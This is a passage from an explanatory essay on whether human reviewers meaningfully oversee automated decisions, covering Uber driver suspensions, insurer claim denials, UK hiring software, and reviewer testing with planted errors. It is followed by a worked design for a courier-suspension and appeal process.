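The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. The court gave this interview more weight than two signatures and a set of protocols. It also denied the driver an explanation of the software, because it limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, since software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final choice.

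The court judged what Uber could prove, without watching the reviewers at work. Uber maintains that people made the decisions, and says the rulings concern only a few drivers whose accounts it closed between 2018 and 2020. The employees in Kraków may have studied every file. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as almost impossible to prove from outside that a human made a decision, so a company that wants its human review recognized has to collect the evidence itself.

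The company also has to explain the software. In October 2023 a court found that Uber still owed two drivers an explanation, and that penalties had reached 584,000 euros. ADCU, the union that backed the drivers, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent them more details of its human review but nothing meaningful about the automated part.

### Rejecting a claim in 1.2 seconds

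In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software identified claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process concerned payment for treatment that patients had already received.

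Later that year, families of patients sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, against the advice of patients' doctors, and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth says the software only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. In early 2025, federal judges let parts of the lawsuits against both insurers go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

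The families also say that patients win more than nine in ten appeals against these denials. According to the lawsuit, about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, so 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and more than 180 reversals. Those reversals are a good reason to investigate the other 99,800 denials, but they do not show how many of those were wrong, because people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

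### Employers who thought they were getting advice

For its report on hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, the British regulator ICO drew on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The regulator concluded that many employers "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Keystone Law, 2026).

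Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* suggests that many employers will have mistakenly assumed they were covered because a recruiter looks at a shortlist at some point. The delivery company could easily make the same mistake, since its recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications while the software rejects the other 380.

Other weaknesses made these mistakes harder to correct. Employers did not consistently let candidates challenge a decision, and many told them too little about how the software used their data, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026).

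Thirty volunteers are not a representative sample of British employers. Companies that knew they had a problem were probably less likely to volunteer, so the true situation may be worse, though the regulator may also have approached employers that automate more than most. The finding is still useful because it shows that sincere managers can be wrong about who makes their decisions. Uber's reviewers could have influenced the outcome, but Uber couldn't show that they had. A recruiter might review a shortlist very well and still have no influence on what happens to candidates ranked too low to be on it.

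### What a reviewer needs

These cases suggest that a reviewer needs independent information, enough time, competence, authority to change the outcome, and freedom from any penalty for doing so. The same five conditions would make it fair to blame the fraud analyst for a mistake. A company can look in its own records for signs that one of them is missing.

| Need | Where it was in doubt | What its absence looks like in the records |
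|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Uber could not show that its team had heard from three drivers | The reviewer opens only the summary, and her reasons repeat its wording |
| Enough time | Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim | Approvals come seconds apart, or 50 share one time stamp |
| Competence | Uber did not show what its reviewers knew | There is no record of training, and the same reviewer decides identical files differently |
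| Authority | Many British recruiters reviewed only the shortlist | Rejections go out before the review, or a manager reverses most of her overrides |
| No penalty | UnitedHealth allegedly disciplined staff who departed from predictions | Overrides drop after a new target or a warning, while the software's error rate stays the same |

None of these signs is conclusive. A reviewer may approve a case quickly because the evidence is overwhelming, and her reasons may look alike because the company gave her a template. A manager who reverses her overrides may be right. But if she approves 50 suspensions in a minute without opening a location trace, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

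*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a somewhat different list, taken from Sterz and others. They hold that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. "Knowledge" is better split into information and competence, because a company provides information with a better screen and competence with training. Motivation is a good addition, and although managers cannot simply supply it, they can at least stop punishing people who have it.

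### 800 cases in a seven-hour day

A reviewer who has to decide 800 cases in a seven-hour day can spend 31.5 seconds on each if she works without breaks or interruptions. If the average error takes five minutes to find, the search model in Lijo's paper implies that she will find about 10 per cent of the errors. With five minutes per case, she would find about 63 per cent, but she could decide only 84 cases a day, so the company would need ten reviewers for all 800.

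Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave people even less time. In their workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks.

These strategies suit a lecturer who wants fair marks overall, but they are riskier when each unchecked case costs someone their income. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that when a system sends only uncertain predictions to a person, the confident ones may get no more than rubber-stamp approval. The prediction about the courier whose phone lost its signal would be one of these, because 14 apparently distant deliveries gave him a score of 0.93.

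The delivery company should first find out how long a proper review takes and how many reviewers it can pay, and then suspend no more couriers than those reviewers can examine. With two reviewers and five minutes per case, the limit is 168 suspensions a day. If the software flags 800 couriers, the other 632 keep working until a reviewer is free.

### Why the override rate proves little

Managers may look at how often a reviewer overrides the software, because the figure is easy to collect. Let *e* again be the software's error rate, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. She then overrides a share of all cases equal to

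*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The company observes only the total, and very different reviewers can produce the same one.

| Software's error rate *e* | Detection rate *d* | Wrongly overturned *f* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 3% | 0% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 3% | 50% | 19% | 20% |

The first two reviewers override equally often, but one is perfect and the other catches no errors. A low override rate can therefore mean that the software is good, that the reviewer is not paying attention, or both. A high rate can mean that the software is bad or that the reviewer overturns sound decisions, perhaps because she dislikes the software or favours certain couriers.

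A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If the rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in the week after a manager complains about overrides, the complaint is a more likely cause than a change in the software. To interpret the rate itself, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

### Planting known errors

Suppose the company takes 100 old suspensions that it later found to be wrong, changes the names and dates, and mixes them into a reviewer's ordinary work. She catches 14. Her measured detection rate is 14 per cent, but she might have done a little better or worse with another 100. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Wilson's interval. If *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of planted cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the interval is

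[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, the range is roughly 9 to 22 per cent. The company doesn't need a more precise figure. Even at the top of the range, she misses nearly four in five wrongful suspensions, and in the earlier cost calculation her review saved more than it cost only if she caught more than about 33 per cent of them.

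Smaller tests are often inconclusive. If she caught 12 of 24 planted cases, her true rate could be from about 31 to 69 per cent, so the company couldn't tell whether her review was worthwhile. It could pool the results of several reviewers, but the average might hide one who catches nothing.

The company also needs to plant suspensions that it knows were right, such as those of couriers who admitted cheating. Otherwise, a reviewer who refused every suspension would get a perfect result.

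The test probably overstates the share of errors she catches, for two reasons. The company can plant only errors that somebody once discovered, and these may have been easier to spot than the ones nobody found. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep her more alert than usual. If 3 per cent of real suspensions are wrong and one case in 20 is a planted error, almost 8 per cent of her cases will contain an error. A result of 80 per cent should therefore be read with some caution, and if she catches only 14 per cent of planted errors, she probably catches even fewer real ones.

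Reviewing one hundred planted cases at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, which costs 250 euros at 30 euros an hour. If a colleague needs half an hour to disguise each file, preparing the cases costs another 1,500 euros. Real couriers also wait longer while the reviewer works on planted cases. If her job includes ringing the courier, a colleague has to play that part.

Planting errors means deceiving employees, so the company should tell reviewers beforehand that it does this and why, without saying which cases are planted. It could also agree the rules with the works council. If most reviewers do badly, the cause is probably the screen, the training or the time they get, and the company should change those before criticising anyone. The test is meant to check the process, and using the results to set pay would make it surveillance of the staff. The company would find it hard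 to justify ignoring a reviewer who repeatedly catches nothing, but it should give her help and another test before any disciplinary meeting.

The company must also protect the couriers whose old files it uses, by removing details that would identify them and making sure that approving a planted suspension cannot lock a real account.

### The courier's suspension, from flag to appeal

Suppose the company redesigns the process that cost the courier a week's wages. Its reviewers have the location traces, the photographs, some training and the final say on each case. They cost 30 euros an hour.

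| Step | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Patterns that no dispatcher would notice | False flags, which people then have to sort out |
| Temporary hold | A limit on losses while somebody investigates | 90 euros a day if the company pays the courier's usual earnings |
| Reviewer's own judgement | An opinion that the score has not influenced | 15 minutes, including a call to the courier (7.50 euros) |
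| Reasoned decision | Something that other people can check and dispute | 5 minutes (2.50 euros) |
| Notice | The information the courier needs to respond | 5 minutes (2.50 euros), and some help to cheats |
| Appeal to someone else | A fresh look, often with new evidence | 45 minutes (22.50 euros) for each appeal |

The flag only opens a file. The courier keeps working unless waiting would be risky, for example because customers are losing groceries every day.

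The temporary hold needs the most care because it seems harmless. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber, defending itself against the Dutch fine of 2026, said its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that people reviewed any permanent ones. CNIL confirms that the regulator still counted the temporary blocks as automated decisions, so while Uber's appeal is pending, the delivery company would be unwise to assume that a short automatic suspension is safe.

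The software could instead apply a milder restriction, such as giving the courier only orders where the customer confirms delivery with a code. He keeps earning, and a cheat can no longer mark a delivery as complete without making it. If the company needs to stop him from working altogether, a person should make that decision first, and the company should pay him in the meantime. The hold should end after two days unless a reviewer extends it, so that the company rather than the courier loses money if there are too few reviewers.

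The reviewer then looks at the location trace, the photographs and the customers' messages, and rings the courier. She writes down a provisional view before she sees the score, so the record will later show whether she formed her own view and how often the score changed it. However, she knows that the software flagged everyone in her queue, so she knows each courier is suspected even before she sees the score. Planted cases help a little because they give her a reason to doubt every file.

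The reviewer's call with the courier is as important as the files, because he can tell her that his phone lost signal and she can then look for this in the trace. Uber's fourth driver had such a conversation, but the other three apparently did not.

Her decision should name the deliveries she relied on, the courier's explanation and her reason for accepting or rejecting it. *Unequal Uncertainty* similarly recommends logs that record whether and why the human agreed with a prediction. She should write at least one sentence specific to the case, because if she can choose "evidence consistent with fraud" from a menu, the company will soon have thousands of identical reasons.

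If she suspends him, the notice should give him those reasons, say how long the suspension will last and explain how to appeal. Many drivers get much less. According to *FareShare* (2025), American ride-hailing drivers can suddenly lose their accounts through a pop-up, text message or email, and the platforms lack clear thresholds for the violations that lead to deactivation. The notice should also state that he can have a person reconsider the case. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a Dutch survey in which almost 40 per cent of people were unaware of this right.

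Uber objected that detailed explanations help people get around its fraud checks, and the objection has some merit. A courier who learns that the model counts deliveries more than 300 metres from the address may cheat from 290 metres instead. But a company can give the main factors and their rough importance without publishing its code. The Amsterdam court required something close to this, namely the factors and their weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, it said the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

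The appeal goes to someone who did not make the first decision and doesn't report to the person who did. A colleague at the next desk may be reluctant to embarrass the first reviewer. The appeal reviewer reads the evidence and the courier's objection before the first reviewer's conclusion, to avoid being anchored by it. The appeal reviewer can also restore the account and order back pay without asking anyone's permission.

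An appeal also needs a deadline that binds the company. If nobody has decided within five working days, the courier should go back to work on orders with a delivery code. The company should keep the photographs until the appeal is over. It should also let him appeal by telephone, in his own language and with a colleague or union representative, because a process that requires a well-written letter will do little for couriers who don't write well. Even then, some honest couriers won't appeal. The appeal reviewer should therefore examine a random sample of unchallenged suspensions and report any recurring errors to whoever is responsible for the model.

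Timing matters more for a rejected job applicant, because an appeal is nearly useless once someone else has the job. The company would have to send rejections at least a week before the interviews and keep one or two interview places free.

Suppose the software flags 100 couriers a day, ten of them honest, and every case goes through all the steps before the appeal. The reviews, decisions and notices take 25 minutes per case and cost 1,250 euros a day. If 20 couriers appeal, that adds 450 euros, and five paid holds of one day add another 450. The total is 2,150 euros a day, and the company needs about eight people. A wrongly suspended courier loses 450 euros in a week, so the process covers its cost if it prevents that loss for five of the ten honest couriers. This estimate leaves out the cheats whom reviewers wrongly clear, which counts against the process. It also leaves out two points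 in its favour, the rent that suspended couriers miss and the hearing that they may be owed whatever it costs.

### Advice on oversight work, and how much of it has been tested

Most recent advice on designing a reviewer's job comes from workshops and theory. The twelve participants in workshops held by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues wanted to understand their role, see how the AI reached its results, make a real contribution, and talk to other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designing a reviewer's screen. The model holds that a job should be stimulating, let people master it, give them some freedom, connect them with others, and make tolerable demands.

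This seems sensible, and a bored reviewer who thinks her work is pointless is unlikely to catch much. But the workshops were designed to find out what overseers want, so they could not show whether reviewers who get it catch more errors. The three-month study of university tutors is a partial test in real work. After the researchers improved the tutors' screens, the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered.

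Gaube and colleagues propose a better standard for judging any of this advice, which is whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework, which came out of researchers' discussions at a 2025 seminar, helps a company decide who should monitor what. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. A company that fills in the framework's template has documented its oversight but has not shown that the oversight works.

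The experiments on remedies for missed errors provide some evidence for hiding the score from reviewers at first and making it easy for them to refuse a courier's suspension. There is much less evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks or having them discuss cases with colleagues, though neither is likely to do much harm.

The company could test the rest itself with planted errors. Suppose its reviewers catch 50 per cent of them, and it hopes a weekly discussion of difficult cases will raise this to 65 per cent. It could hold the discussions with a random half of the reviewers and compare the two groups. It would need about 170 planted cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. That is a lot for one company, which may be why so much of this advice remains untested. A vendor with 50 customers could run such a test more easily.

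### When not to automate

Sometimes no reviewer could check a score properly. If the company keeps no photographs, and its only record of a delivery is the location data that the model has already used, a reviewer can check the score only against the courier's word. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may be impossible in some situations. The company should then collect better evidence, such as delivery codes, before it lets software suspend anyone.

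Automation also makes little sense when there are few cases. If the company suspects ten couriers a month and a proper investigation takes two hours, a person can investigate them all for 600 euros a month. Building and testing a model and training people to oversee it would probably cost more. The company could also hardly measure how well reviewers catch errors, because 100 planted errors would equal ten months of real cases.

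The same applies if the company can't afford the reviews. If it can pay 15 euros each morning for someone to click through the cases, but not 2,150 euros to have them investigated, it can't afford to suspend 100 couriers a day and should investigate only the most serious suspicions.

A company can often automate the harmless part of a decision. Software could close weak fraud cases without bothering anybody, but only a person could suspend a courier. In hiring, software could suggest which applicants a recruiter should read first, but only the recruiter could reject anyone. The recruiter would then have to read far enough down the list that its order didn't determine the outcome. A decision to close an account permanently should always start with a person examining the original evidence, because once the account is closed, the courier may have nothing left to appeal for.

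Leaving a decision to people has its own risks. A dispatcher may have a grudge against a courier, or distrust couriers whose accents he finds hard to follow. The company can give its dispatchers the same disguised files that it would use to test reviewers, and see whether they do better than the automated process. But the comparison should include the whole cost of that process. For the office job, the recruiter can read all 400 applications in 20 hours, for about 600 euros. Unless the company fills such jobs all year round, building, testing and overseeing a model that rejects applicants will probably cost more than that.
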